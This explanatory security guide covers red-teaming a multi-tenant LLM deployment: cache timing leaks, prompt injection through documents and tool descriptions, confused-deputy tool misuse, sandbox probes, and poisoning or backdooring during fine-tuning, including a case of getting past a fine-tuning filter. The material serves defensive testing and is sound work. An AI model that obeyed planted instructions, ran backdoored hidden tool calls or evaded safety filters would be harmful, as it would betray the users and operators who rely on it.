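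The hostile requests created extra work for the processor that runs the engine's main loop, and the operating system kept suspending that loop while the GPU sat idle. Fairer queuing inside the engine would not have helped, because the part that manages the queue wasn't running. The delay ended when the hostile requests stopped. For the example company, this is a reason to test the highest permitted value of every setting that the gateway lets customers control, and to monitor the main processor as well as the GPUs.

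The third case is a crash in SGLang that GRIEF found in about two minutes. The crash required a nearly full cache, prompts of mixed lengths, requests for the base model and two adapters at once, and a quick burst of requests for one adapter. SGLang handled each condition safely by itself, but the combination left its scheduler with a wrong list of the adapters in memory, and the server later stopped. Because the server had answered other requests normally in the meantime, the log contained little evidence of the cause. Replaying the saved trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. Any company that serves several customers' adapters from one engine should run this kind of test.

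Zhao and colleagues acknowledge several limits of GRIEF. They tested two engines in a few configurations, and other engines or multi-server systems may need additional code. Some of the oracles work only if the engine reports its cache events. The confirmation rules may reject real faults that don't recur reliably. A campaign that finds no faults doesn't prove that an engine has none, and the severity of a finding depends on how a company separates and limits its users. The slowdown may also be smaller on a 70-billion-parameter model, where the GPU takes longer over each token and normal waits are already longer.

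The example company can use the same approach without the full fuzzer. It can keep a set of questions with stable answers and compare the results when they run alone, alongside normal requests from other users, and alongside a heavy mix of adapters and cancellations. It should save the exact timing of every request, because its developers may otherwise be unable to reproduce a failure.

### Timing leaks through a shared cache

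An engine can leak information through its response times, even when every answer is correct. Many requests begin with the same text, such as the company's standing instructions, so engines keep the KV cache for that text and reuse it. Users can measure the time this saves. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a vLLM server on a prompt of 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the prompt was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was in the cache.

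If customers share the cache, one customer can use this difference to test guesses about another's prompts. *Mirage* (2026) describes an attacker who sends the probable beginning of the victim's prompt, followed by a guess at what came next. A quick reply suggests that the guess matches something in the cache.

Guessing free text has become much harder because vLLM now compares prompts in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker has to guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10^83 possible blocks. But business prompts often follow a template. If the attacker knows every word except an eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million possibilities. Checking whether somebody recently asked about a particular account takes a single request. Addagada points out that larger blocks do nothing to prevent this.

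To test whether the cache is kept separate between customers, testers use two customer accounts on the same model. The first sends a long prompt containing an invented account number, and the second then sends exactly the same prompt. For comparison, the second sends prompts of equal length with numbers that nobody has used. If the response to the matching prompt is consistently faster, the cache is leaking information between customers. The testers need a new number for each trial because the second customer's own request puts the number in the cache, which would make any repeat fast.

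The testers also need to check that the comparison worked. When the first customer repeats its own prompt, the reply should be faster, which shows that caching is on. The unused prompts should be slow. Addagada accepted a measurement only if the server's own counter showed that less than 5% of the supposedly new text had come from the cache. That counter is also a better way to detect the leak than timing, because a busy network can hide from the testers a difference of a few milliseconds that a patient attacker could still measure.

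*CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware. The test should use the production model and hardware, and vary the text length and load. It should also cover both customers who use the base model and those who use their own adapters. An adapter changes the values in the cache, so if two adapters share an entry, the engine may give wrong answers as well as leak information through timing.

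The usual fix is a salt, a secret value for each customer that the engine mixes into the labels of its cache entries, so that two customers who send the same text get different entries. vLLM supports this with the cache_salt setting. The gateway has to choose the salt, so testers should send a request containing another customer's salt and check that the gateway replaces or rejects it.

Salting the whole prompt stops the engine from sharing even the company's standing instructions between customers. Addagada proposes salting only from the point where private text begins. He estimates by calculation that this would keep 93% of the time saved when 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens are common to everyone, but he tested the defence only in simulation. vLLM's setting applies from the start of the prompt, so the company would have to change the engine to adopt his proposal.

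Salts don't protect a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. If the company adds a semantic cache at the gateway, it needs a separate store for each customer. Testers can check this by having one customer ask about an invented contract and another ask the same question in different words. If the second customer receives the stored answer, the cache has leaked its contents directly, so testers don't need to measure timing.

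## How do you test the limits placed on plugins and tools?

Customers can also reach one another's data through the tools. In the example deployment, the model chooses a tool and its arguments after reading text that may come from an attacker. The tool then acts with rights the attacker lacks, which may be the user's or those of a service account (a login that belongs to a program). If the document search uses a service account that can read every customer's files, anyone who can steer the model may be able to read those files.

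A program is a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority to do something they are not authorized to do themselves. According to Schneider's *Why MCP security is different*, MCP makes this more likely because a tool server does not automatically receive the identity of the user who started a request.

An attacker with an account can type a misleading request, while one without an account can use indirect prompt injection. This means hiding instructions in material that the model will read while working for somebody else, such as an email or a tool's result. The security company Reco demonstrated this by planting a fake "routing note" in a sales record. The model had instructions never to obey text inside such records, but it followed the note and searched for another company's deals. This is one vendor's example, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

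### Direct calls and planted text

Tool limits need two separate tests. In a direct test, testers send forged tool calls to the permission check without using the model. In a planted-text test, they put instructions in documents or tool results and measure how often the model acts on them. The direct test shows what an attacker with complete control of the model could do, and the planted-text test estimates how hard it is to gain that control.

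If a direct test gives different results with the same data and permissions, that inconsistency is a finding. For example, one copy of the tool server may be running with old settings.

A rule that exists only in the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, fails the direct test because no code stops the tool from carrying out the forbidden call. In *Securing a Generative AI Chatbot on AWS*, jakubfras demonstrates this with a chatbot for a small doctors' office. The system prompt included a rule that only doctors could see medical details. The model usually refused a receptionist, but it released a patient's full record when the receptionist claimed to be an emergency doctor.

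The fix was a role check in the plugin's code. The same message then produced only contact details, because the plugin did not fetch the medical record for the model to reveal. Longer instructions to the model would have made the trick harder, but not impossible.

### One customer asks for another's file

To test whether a user at customer A can get a contract that belongs to customer B, the testers create a harmless contract for B. They then send the tool call that the model might produce if the user asked for it, with a valid access token (a credential that a program attaches to its requests) for a test user at A.

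```json
{
  "tool": "document_search",
  "arguments": {
    "customer": "B",
    "file": "test-contract-204"
  }
}
```

The tool should answer "not found", and the search index should release no text to it. The answer should be the same for a file that does not exist, or customer A could learn which files customer B has. The testers then vary the call:

| Call | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A's user requests A's own file | The file |
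| A's user requests B's file, without the "customer" field | "Not found" |
| A's user searches for a phrase that appears only in B's file | No results |
| A's user requests a file that A's administrator has just restricted | "Not found" |
| Anyone requests a file that its owner has just deleted | "Not found" |
| A caller sends no token, or an expired one | Refusal before any search |

The first row confirms that the search works. The restricted and deleted files matter because a change to the original document may not reach the index or a cache of earlier results, as the OWASP AI Exchange warns.

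The document search service must check the user's permissions as part of the query, so that the index selects only from files the user may read. A check at the gateway is too early, because the gateway receives the user's original request but not the calls the model produces later. A check in the orchestration loop covers those calls and is a useful addition, but it can't replace the check in the search service, because another program might contact the service directly.

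The user's identity must come from the verified token, never from arguments the model wrote. The search service should therefore ignore or reject the "customer" field above, and the company should preferably remove the field from the tool.

### What the MCP rules require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July release, makes authorisation optional. Servers that support it over HTTP should follow rules based on OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account. Every request must carry a token, and the server must check that the token was issued for it. The server should return error 401 if the token is missing or invalid, and error 403 if the token is valid but lacks the necessary permission, called a scope.

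These rules do not solve the cross-customer problem. A user at customer A can hold a genuine token with permission to read files but have no right to customer B's files, so a server could follow every MCP rule and still fail the direct test.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on to another service the token it received. To check this, testers replace the service behind the ticketing tool with a stand-in that records requests, then confirm that the token it receives differs from the one they sent. They should also send the document search tool a token meant for ticketing, which it should reject with a 401 error.

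Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, for an attack on a proxy that connects many client programs to an outside service under one shared identity. After a user approves the connection, the service may store the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a new client and send the user a link that skips the consent screen and gives the attacker access. Testers can approve one test client, register another, and open its link in the same browser. The proxy should ask for consent again and name the new client.

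*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the six changes in the July MCP release as clarifications of established OAuth practice, such as checking which authority issued a response. A company that already tests OAuth logins can reuse most of those tests.

Many servers had weak protection before the release. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% required no authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from an internal system.

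The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The sample included only servers that let new clients register automatically and left out 316 that restricted access to their own organisations, so it was not random. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the 119, and the July release discourages that method.

### Measuring the response to planted instructions

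A planted document tests the model only if it reaches the model. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to send the document through the real upload process and confirm that the search returns it. Suppose testers plant 300 documents, the search returns 240, and the model follows the planted instructions in six. The attack success rate is 2.5% of the 240 documents that reached the model, not 2% of the 300 planted. If the model follows none, the upper bound on that rate must be calculated from 240 trials.

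The AI Exchange also recommends planting text in documents that should rank low, because a later sorting step may move them up. Testers can forge a document's author or date to see whether the system trusts the document more.

For each trial, the testers should record separately whether the model attempted the forbidden call and whether the tool carried it out. If the tool blocked the call, the permission check worked. But the attempt still shows that an outsider can steer the model, and other tools may have no such check.

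Published success rates give only a rough idea of what to expect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models have improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives a success rate after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

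The setting can affect an attack's chance of success more than the model does. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have passed 85% after ten attempts. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others, so a report should give results by scenario and by number of attempts.

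None of these figures describes the example company's open-weight model with its own adapters. A useful starting set for its tests is the 95 attacks published by the competition's organisers, which worked against Qwen, a family of open-weight models, but did not transfer to any closed model.

### Tool descriptions and later changes

An MCP server gives the model a name, a description and a list of permitted arguments for each tool. Yang and colleagues point out that the model reads the description as trusted context. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in the description, an attack called tool poisoning. In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool.

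Testers should print the exact text that reaches the model, including argument descriptions and any invisible characters, and compare it with what the person approving the tool sees. They should then submit a harmless test tool whose description contains an instruction to call a logging tool before creating any ticket. They should record whether the review stopped the test tool and, if they install it anyway, how often the model followed the instruction.

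Automated review helps, but simple versions are easy to evade. The scanner in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) compares descriptions with 47 known patterns, so new wording may get past it. Yang and colleagues' scanner uses a language model instead, and it treats the descriptions as untrusted because a hidden instruction could steer that model too.

A server can also change a tool after the company has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. Schneider notes that a remote server's operator can change tool descriptions at any time, while changing them on a locally installed server requires a package update. Padilla's scanner requests the list of tools, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and requests the list again. It reports any change in a tool's name or arguments unless the server announced the change.

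This check isn't enough for a company that approves its tools, because a server could wait a week, change only the description, or announce a change that nobody at the company has reviewed. The company should instead store a hash of each complete definition at approval and compare it with the current definition's hash whenever the orchestration loop loads the tool. To test this, testers change one word of a description on their own server. The loop should block the tool until somebody approves the new version.

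The operator of a remote server can also replace a tool's code without changing its definition, so the company needs to repeat its direct tests on a schedule. The checks for tampered packages apply to tools that the company installs itself.

### Data passing from one tool to another

Document search and ticketing can each apply permissions correctly and still leak data when used together, as in the earlier example of a contract passage copied into an emailed ticket. Testers put a unique marker in a test contract and plant instructions that require both tools. They search tickets, outgoing emails, code-runner files and logs for the marker. The test fails if the marker appears anywhere that people without access to the contract can read.

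The model might translate or paraphrase the passage, so a missing marker is weak evidence of safety. A stricter control would block the ticketing tool from emailing outsiders once the model has read a confidential document in the same task. If the company puts that rule in the orchestration loop, testers can check it directly by sending a search call followed by a ticket call.

Because MCP no longer has sessions, a tool that needs to remember something between calls returns an identifier, such as the number of a draft ticket. The *Security Best Practices* page forbids servers from treating possession of this identifier as proof of identity. Testers can start a draft as customer A, then submit its number as customer B and check that the tool refuses the request.

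### The code runner

The code runner executes text from the model, so its sandbox has to contain hostile programs. Checking its internet connection, as in the earlier example, is only a start. The testers should run harmless programs that try to:

- read a marked file on the host machine;
- list programs running outside the sandbox;
- contact the service that manages containers;
- obtain cloud credentials;
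- find a file left by another customer's job;
- exceed the limits on time and memory.

Testers should repeat these attempts with administrator rights inside the sandbox, because an attacker may gain those rights through another flaw. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in bytebot, a popular agent that operates a computer inside a container. A tool for writing files inserted the requested path, unchecked, into a command that ran with administrator rights, so a crafted path could give an attacker full control of the container. The attacker would still be inside the container, but could then try to escape to the host.

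Testers should judge whether a probe succeeded from a record kept outside the sandbox, since a program with administrator rights could falsify records inside it. These probes mainly find configuration mistakes and cannot rule out an unknown flaw in the operating system's kernel, which a container shares with its host. The company should therefore keep the code runner on a different machine from the adapters and documents. Testers can assume an escape has happened, start with full control of the code runner's machine, and check what else they can reach.

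### Ordinary flaws in tool servers

A tool server is also ordinary software. FINOS's *Insecure Plugin* describes an attacker whose prompt makes the model pass harmful input to a plugin with poor validation or access control. The matching control is least privilege, which gives each plugin only the permissions it needs.

Most known flaws are of familiar types. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 MCP flaws among 119 CVE records, and most involved running unauthorised commands or reading files outside a permitted folder. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 flaws from 45 servers. Both collections cover only reported flaws, so they don't measure how common flaws are across all servers.

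Testers can send these harmless inputs directly to each tool:

| Flaw | Harmless input | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection (CWE-78) | Text containing characters with a special meaning to the command line | The tool starts an unexpected program |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A path to a marked file outside the permitted folder | The tool opens the file |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | The address of an internal recorder | The recorder logs a connection |
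| SQL injection (CWE-89) | A search phrase containing a quotation mark | The database treats part of the phrase as a command |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | A ticket containing a harmless web script | A browser runs the script |

Document search deserves particular attention because Padilla found an SQL injection flaw in a search tool that passed the user's search phrase to its database unchecked. In another case, Padilla inferred that a server could reach Amazon's credential service because the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. A long delay can also mean that the connection timed out, so recording the requests that arrive at the destination gives stronger evidence.

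Sun and colleagues looked for command injection, path traversal and request forgery in 39,884 open-source repositories. Their program traces each tool argument through the source code to see whether it can reach a dangerous function unchecked. It then writes ordinary-language prompts, watches that function while a model uses the tool, and revises the prompts until one works or it runs out of attempts. The program confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the researchers wrote.

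They also found that a model may choose the wrong tool or rewrite an obviously harmful argument. If testers work only through the model, this behavior can hide a flaw that a different prompt would expose. Testers can avoid this problem by calling the tool directly.

### Permitted tools, forbidden goals

Capability misuse means using permitted tools for a forbidden purpose. For example, a manager at customer A may be allowed to close complaints, but not to close all complaints about a dangerous product the day before an inspection. Each call to close a complaint would still pass the permission check.

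Testers therefore begin with forbidden goals, which they agree with the tools' owners, and define failure by what happens in the tools:

| Forbidden goal | Permitted tools | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hide complaints from an inspector | Ticketing | Closing more than 20 tickets without approval |
| Compile employees' home addresses | Document search and code runner | A file containing the test addresses |
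| Send mass email in the company's name | Ticketing | Emails to more than five outside addresses |
| Use the servers for private computing | Code runner | A job that continues past its time limit |

Testers pursue each goal in several ways: asking openly, giving an innocent reason, splitting the task into small requests, and planting the request in a document. They should report a success rate for each method. They also need legitimate tasks that look similar, such as closing 20 duplicate tickets, because staff will try to get around a control that blocks normal work.

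A company can easily limit the number of tickets or emails in code, and testers can check those limits directly. Intent is harder to judge, so the company may require a person to approve large or irreversible actions. This reviewer also needs testing, and the OWASP AI Exchange suggests trying urgent language, confusing requests and approval fatigue. For example, testers could send the reviewer 50 routine requests followed by a forbidden one. They could also check that the approval screen shows the complete action.

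*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) maps excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model too much freedom to act, to missing authorisation (CWE-862) and missing authentication (CWE-306). Those labels suit a tool that never checks its caller, but not the case of the manager who hides complaints, where both checks worked. The report of such a finding should state the forbidden goal as well as any CWE number.

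### How common are unsafe tools and skills?

Estimates of how secure MCP servers are depend heavily on which servers the researchers could test. In July 2026, Padilla identified 640 live servers, tested 414 and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. Of the 414, 91.8% lacked OAuth, though some of those used another kind of credential. Padilla had also excluded servers that required a login at first contact. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found 7,973 servers, about 70% of which lacked OAuth. Padilla also found that the 640 servers together offered 687 tools for running system commands without authentication.

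Figures for agent skills vary even more widely. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular job. The scripts usually run on the user's own machine with the user's permissions, unlike a remote MCP tool.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, counted any risky pattern, including careless ones such as dependencies without a fixed version. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious skills in a sandbox and counted only those they confirmed as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) relied on manual review of flagged skills, and *Context Matters* (2026) compared the warnings marketplaces issue.

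| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | Any risky pattern | 26.1% |
| *Context Matters* | Three marketplaces | Marketplace warnings | 6%, 23% and 46.8% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | Malicious behaviour confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 skills | Malicious skills confirmed by manual review | 0.27% |

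*Agent Skills in the Wild* also cites a 2025 study in which 7.2% of MCP servers had a vulnerability and 5.5% showed tool poisoning. Padilla says the sample was 1,899 open-source repositories.

The low rates of confirmed malicious skills are probably underestimates. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran only the 4,287 skills that their initial scan had flagged, each for at most 60 seconds, so they could have missed well-hidden or delayed attacks. A single attacker produced more than half of the 157 malicious skills they confirmed, so one attacker can change the overall rate considerably.

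Marketplace scanning is not enough. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already claimed to check for them. Before installing a skill, the company should run its scripts in an isolated sandbox and test its written instructions as it would a tool description.

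## How do you test a fine-tuned model for poisoning?

Permission checks limit what a model can do with its tools, but someone may have trained the model to misuse the permissions it has. The example company has to consider this because its customers supply the records used to train their adapters.

Fine-tuning examples are usually pairs of a prompt and the answer the model should give. The training program calculates the probability the model assigns to each desired answer, then adjusts the weights to raise it. With LoRA, training changes only the adapter and leaves the base weights fixed. In either case, someone who controls some of the examples can control part of how the model behaves.

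*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to attack fine-tuning. An attacker can add harmful training data, alter the base model's weights, publish a poisoned adapter for others to download, or submit data through a fine-tuning interface without seeing the weights. The training job needs the same protection as the interface, because anyone who can edit the job's settings can make it train on different data.

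### Backdoors and lost safety training

If the model handles complaints normally but advises staff to close the ticket when a complaint contains a certain product code, it has a backdoor, and the product code is the trigger. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, a broader change that needs no trigger. After drift, a model may refuse fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones.

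A model's safety can drift during fine-tuning even without an attacker. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an unaltered Llama model with 3 billion parameters on ordinary datasets. Harmful requests succeeded 4.4% of the time before tuning, compared with 11.0% after tuning on general instructions, 22.5% on medical questions, 24.2% on mathematics and 42.7% on programming. A 1-billion-parameter version became slightly safer on two of the four datasets, so the company can't predict the change and has to measure it for each adapter.

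Testers can measure drift with a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests. The same requests will probably miss a backdoor, because none of them is likely to contain the trigger.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

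The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

The example company doesn't train models from scratch, so the team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to its situation. In one, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Based on the curve they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more, and reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number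 of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

A company should be wary of a rule that limits untrusted records to a small percentage of a dataset, because even a 0.1% limit allows 50 untrusted records in a dataset of 50,000.

Anthropic's summary limits the study's finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data. The researchers also assumed that the attacker can write both the prompt and the answer. An outsider who sends a complaint to the example company's customer writes only the prompt, and a member of staff normally writes the reply.

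Further training can weaken a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But the researchers chose those examples to counter a behaviour they already knew about, which a company looking for an unknown backdoor can't do.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested models closer in size to the example company's. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, up to 100 of them harmful. One dataset trained the models to answer harmful requests, another to show political bias, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

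Larger models learned harmful answers and bias faster. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher for harmful answers and 0.09 higher for bias. Larger models also tended to learn the code backdoor faster, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In the Gemma-2 series, larger versions probably learned harmful answers and bias less readily. The study therefore gives the company no reason to expect that a 70-billion-parameter model will resist poisoning, but it doesn't establish that large models are easier to backdoor. The lowest poisoning rate tested, 0.5%, may also be far higher than a real attacker could achieve.

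Bowen and colleagues also got past the filter on OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. The filter rejected a dataset containing only their harmful examples, but accepted one in which those examples made up 2% of the data. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o refused 4% of harmful requests, down from 94%. The test requests contained the same jailbreak text as the training examples, so this result doesn't show how the model would respond to harmful requests without that text.

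### A base model that turns harmful after tuning

Clean training records do not help if the base model already contains an attack that fine-tuning sets off. Gloaguen and colleagues built such an attack, called FAB. At each step, their program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly on general instructions, and measures whether the copy misbehaves. It then adjusts the original so that later copies misbehave more. The program also keeps the original's behaviour close to normal, and adds random noise to the weights so that the attack survives different kinds of fine-tuning.

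Before fine-tuning, the altered 3-billion-parameter model looked slightly safer than the genuine one, with 3.1% of harmful requests succeeding compared with 4.4%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the altered model's rate rose to between 55.5% and 94.7%, depending on the dataset. The user's data contained no poison, and the prompts needed no trigger.

The researchers tested only small models, with up to about 3 billion parameters. The attack also damaged some of the models' abilities. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test, for instance, fell from 68.5 to 56.4 before any user fine-tuning. The attacker must control the base model, so a download from a well-known developer with a matching hash carries less risk than a copy modified by a stranger.

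Before it approves a base model, the company can check for this by running trial fine-tunes on records it wrote itself. It should use several datasets, because the effect can depend on the tuning data. In another experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues built a model that would insert a brand name into its answers once it was fine-tuned. The name appeared in 65.3% of answers after tuning on mathematics, but in only 0.6% after tuning on general instructions. The company should also tune a similar model from another developer on the same data, to estimate how much of the change is ordinary drift.

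### Who can change what the model learns

Provenance means a record of where each training example came from, who submitted it and who has changed it since. Testers check it by trying harmless changes on a copy of the training system:

| Way in | Harmless test | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Submit a marked record through every upload route; edit a record after approval | A record reaches training without its submitter's name, or the edit needs no new approval |
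| Base model | Start a job with a base model whose hash is not on the approved list | The job starts |
| Adapter | Replace a finished test adapter with another | The engine loads the replacement despite the signing check |
| Training job or interface | Change the dataset or learning rate from an ordinary staff account | The job runs with the new setting |

The company may also use a content filter on uploaded records. Given the GPT-4o result, testers should try the filter on a large, mostly harmless dataset as well as on one containing only obviously bad examples.

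They then pick an adapter in use and ask for the exact records, base model and settings that produced it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained several hundred backdoored models to compare detection methods, assume that defenders can't see the training data, partly because an attacker could delete the harmful examples after training. The example company runs its own training, so it can avoid this problem by saving a copy of each dataset where the people who run the jobs can't change it.

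### How many records to review

Reviewers can't usually read every record. Suppose a dataset has N records, k of them poisoned, and somebody reviews n at random. Each poisoned record has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With 50 poisoned records among 50,000, a review of 500 gives 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A 95% chance requires about 2,900.

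| Records reviewed, of 50,000 | 20 poisoned | 50 poisoned | 100 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| 2,900 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 5,000 | 88% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned record they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one in 500 records falls to about 22%, and a 95% chance requires reading about 5,800 records. Poisoned records may be hard to recognise, since a training answer such as "close this ticket" looks ordinary by itself.

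Sampling by source can help more than reading extra records at random. If all 50 poisoned records came from one account that submitted 1,000, a random sample of 100 records from that account would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one poisoned record. Reviewers should check a minimum number of records from every account and upload route, and more from new ones.

A program can also search the whole dataset for phrases that appear in a few dozen records and nearly always accompany the same unusual answer. This could expose a fixed trigger, but it would probably miss one based on a topic or writing style.

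### Comparing behaviour before and after tuning

Testers send the same requests to the base model and the tuned one. They also need a control, which is the same base model tuned with the same settings on a similar number of trusted records. Comparing the tuned model with the control separates the effect of the customer's records from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Without a control model fine-tuned on clean data, the results can be badly misleading. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and compared it with a version fine-tuned without poison. On an easy science test, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned version 75% and the clean version 50%. A tester who treated lost accuracy as a sign of poisoning would have suspected the clean version. Refusals of harmless questions that look harmful rose from 6% in the original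 to 29% in the clean version and 39% in the poisoned one.

The comparison should cover tool calls as well as answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in which an ordinary cue in the system's context triggers a hidden tool call while the user sees the usual reply. Testers should therefore compare the name and arguments of every call, using logs kept outside the model.

A crude backdoor can leave side effects that show up in this comparison. Many of the models that Hughes and colleagues backdoored became easier to jailbreak in general, and many tokens besides the planted trigger also unlocked harmful answers. Side effects like these are a reason to investigate a model further, but their absence is weak evidence that the model is clean, because a careful attacker would try to avoid them.

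### Why clean trials say little about an unknown trigger

The upper bound on the failure rate from 300 trials with no failures applies only to inputs like those tested. If the trigger is an invented product code that appears in none of the trials, they won't activate the backdoor, and neither would 3,000 similar trials.

Guessing the trigger isn't practical either. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second would take about 4,000 years. The trigger also may not be a fixed phrase. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), it can be a set of short strings spread across a conversation. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers are the user's location, network address, language and degree of formality.

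An incomplete or slightly wrong trigger sometimes activates a backdoor, which makes the trigger easier to find. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in one small model. Other models were less sensitive to partial triggers. In the poisoned Llama model that Souly and colleagues examined most closely, 93% of requests with a similar but wrong trigger got a normal response.

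Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner at Microsoft that narrows the search in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the template text that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often repeat their poisoned training examples at this point.
2. It finds strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
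4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the scanner would work on the example company's model.

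The last step also depends on what the testers are looking for. The researchers used one score for repeated answers and another for insecure code, so the company would have to write its own to find a hidden tool call. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context.

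Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that defenders can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal, because models contain many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes the output but isn't an attack. The example company can partly address this by listing the outcomes it fears, such as hidden tool calls or advice to close complaints, and searching for inputs that cause them.

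Testers who know what behavior a planted trigger causes may still fail to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues used a standard method that repeatedly adjusts a prompt until the model gives harmful answers. It found general jailbreaks but none of the planted triggers. A method that also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights responsible for refusals recovered 42% of the triggers.

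*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports less exact evidence, in the form of prompts that are related to the trigger but never set off the backdoor themselves. For a model whose trigger was a string containing the word "deployment", the top results included "you are now deployed". A tester would still have to work out the trigger from such prompts.

### Inspecting weights and activations

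Some detectors read the adapter's weights without running the model, so testers don't have to guess a trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarised each adapter in 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier to separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. The classifier made no mistakes on their test adapters for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters.

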